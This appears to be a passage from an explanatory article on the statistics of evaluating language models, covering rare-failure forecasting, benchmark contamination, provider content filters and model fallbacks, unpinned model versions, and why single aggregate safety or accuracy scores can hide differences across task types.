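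A tester who can't run every prompt 150 times can start with the ones most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the short test to rank the clean prompts by risk. Testing the riskiest 10 percent in depth would have found 25.4 percent of Qwen's hidden failures. Choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well.

Some failures are too rare to find by repetition. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, a service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 100 failures daily. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no examples. The samples then can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that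 is ten billion times smaller.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate the risk of a rare behaviour from a smaller test. The researchers estimate how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, then measure how the risk from the worst queries rises as the sample grows. With 1,000 queries, they can compare the riskiest 1 percent with the riskiest 0.1 percent and extend the trend to the riskiest 0.001 percent, which would appear in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

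In one study, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but with that margin of error, a forecast of 1 percent could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. The forecasts may also be wrong if real users send different kinds of queries from those in the sample.

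### What more runs can't fix

Jarmak warns that more runs can reduce uncertainty about the wrong set of tasks. Haase and colleagues collected 12,000 responses, but all of them were about a plastic bottle. They expect chance to matter in other open-ended writing too, but say the percentages may differ for coding or mathematics, which more responses about bottles could not test.

Repeating a prompt also can't reveal whether a model saw the test during training. A model that has memorised an answer may give it in every run, which makes the result look more reliable. *Jais 3* describes removing benchmark questions from the added training data, but its models were built on existing ones, and its evaluation code doesn't check whether a model has seen a question before. Writing new prompts and keeping them private is a more direct safeguard.

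A response recorded under a model's name may reflect other parts of the provider's service. In the study by Saebo and colleagues, 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals came from a provider's content filter or a switch to another model. When the filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5, the service could fall back to Opus 5. The refusal rates therefore describe the whole service, and a provider can change its filter without renaming the model.

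Providers can also update the model. Jarmak recommends testing a fixed version or, if the provider doesn't offer one, saying so in the results. Without a fixed version, runs from different weeks may come from different models, and a tester could mistake an update for random variation.

Finally, a score may not measure a general trait, even if its name suggests one. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 96.4 percent of *BARC-Bench*'s file tasks but only 65.6 percent of its communication tasks, excluding tasks where the request itself conflicted with a safety boundary. Calling the model "72.7 percent safe" would hide that difference. Gemini 3 Flash answered about 97 percent of the Scrum questions correctly with its best prompt, but only four of eight sampled questions about stakeholders and customers.

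A model's results on one kind of task may not predict its results on others. In the plastic-bottle study, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality with all ten prompts, which is some evidence that it does well at that task whatever the prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other prompts.
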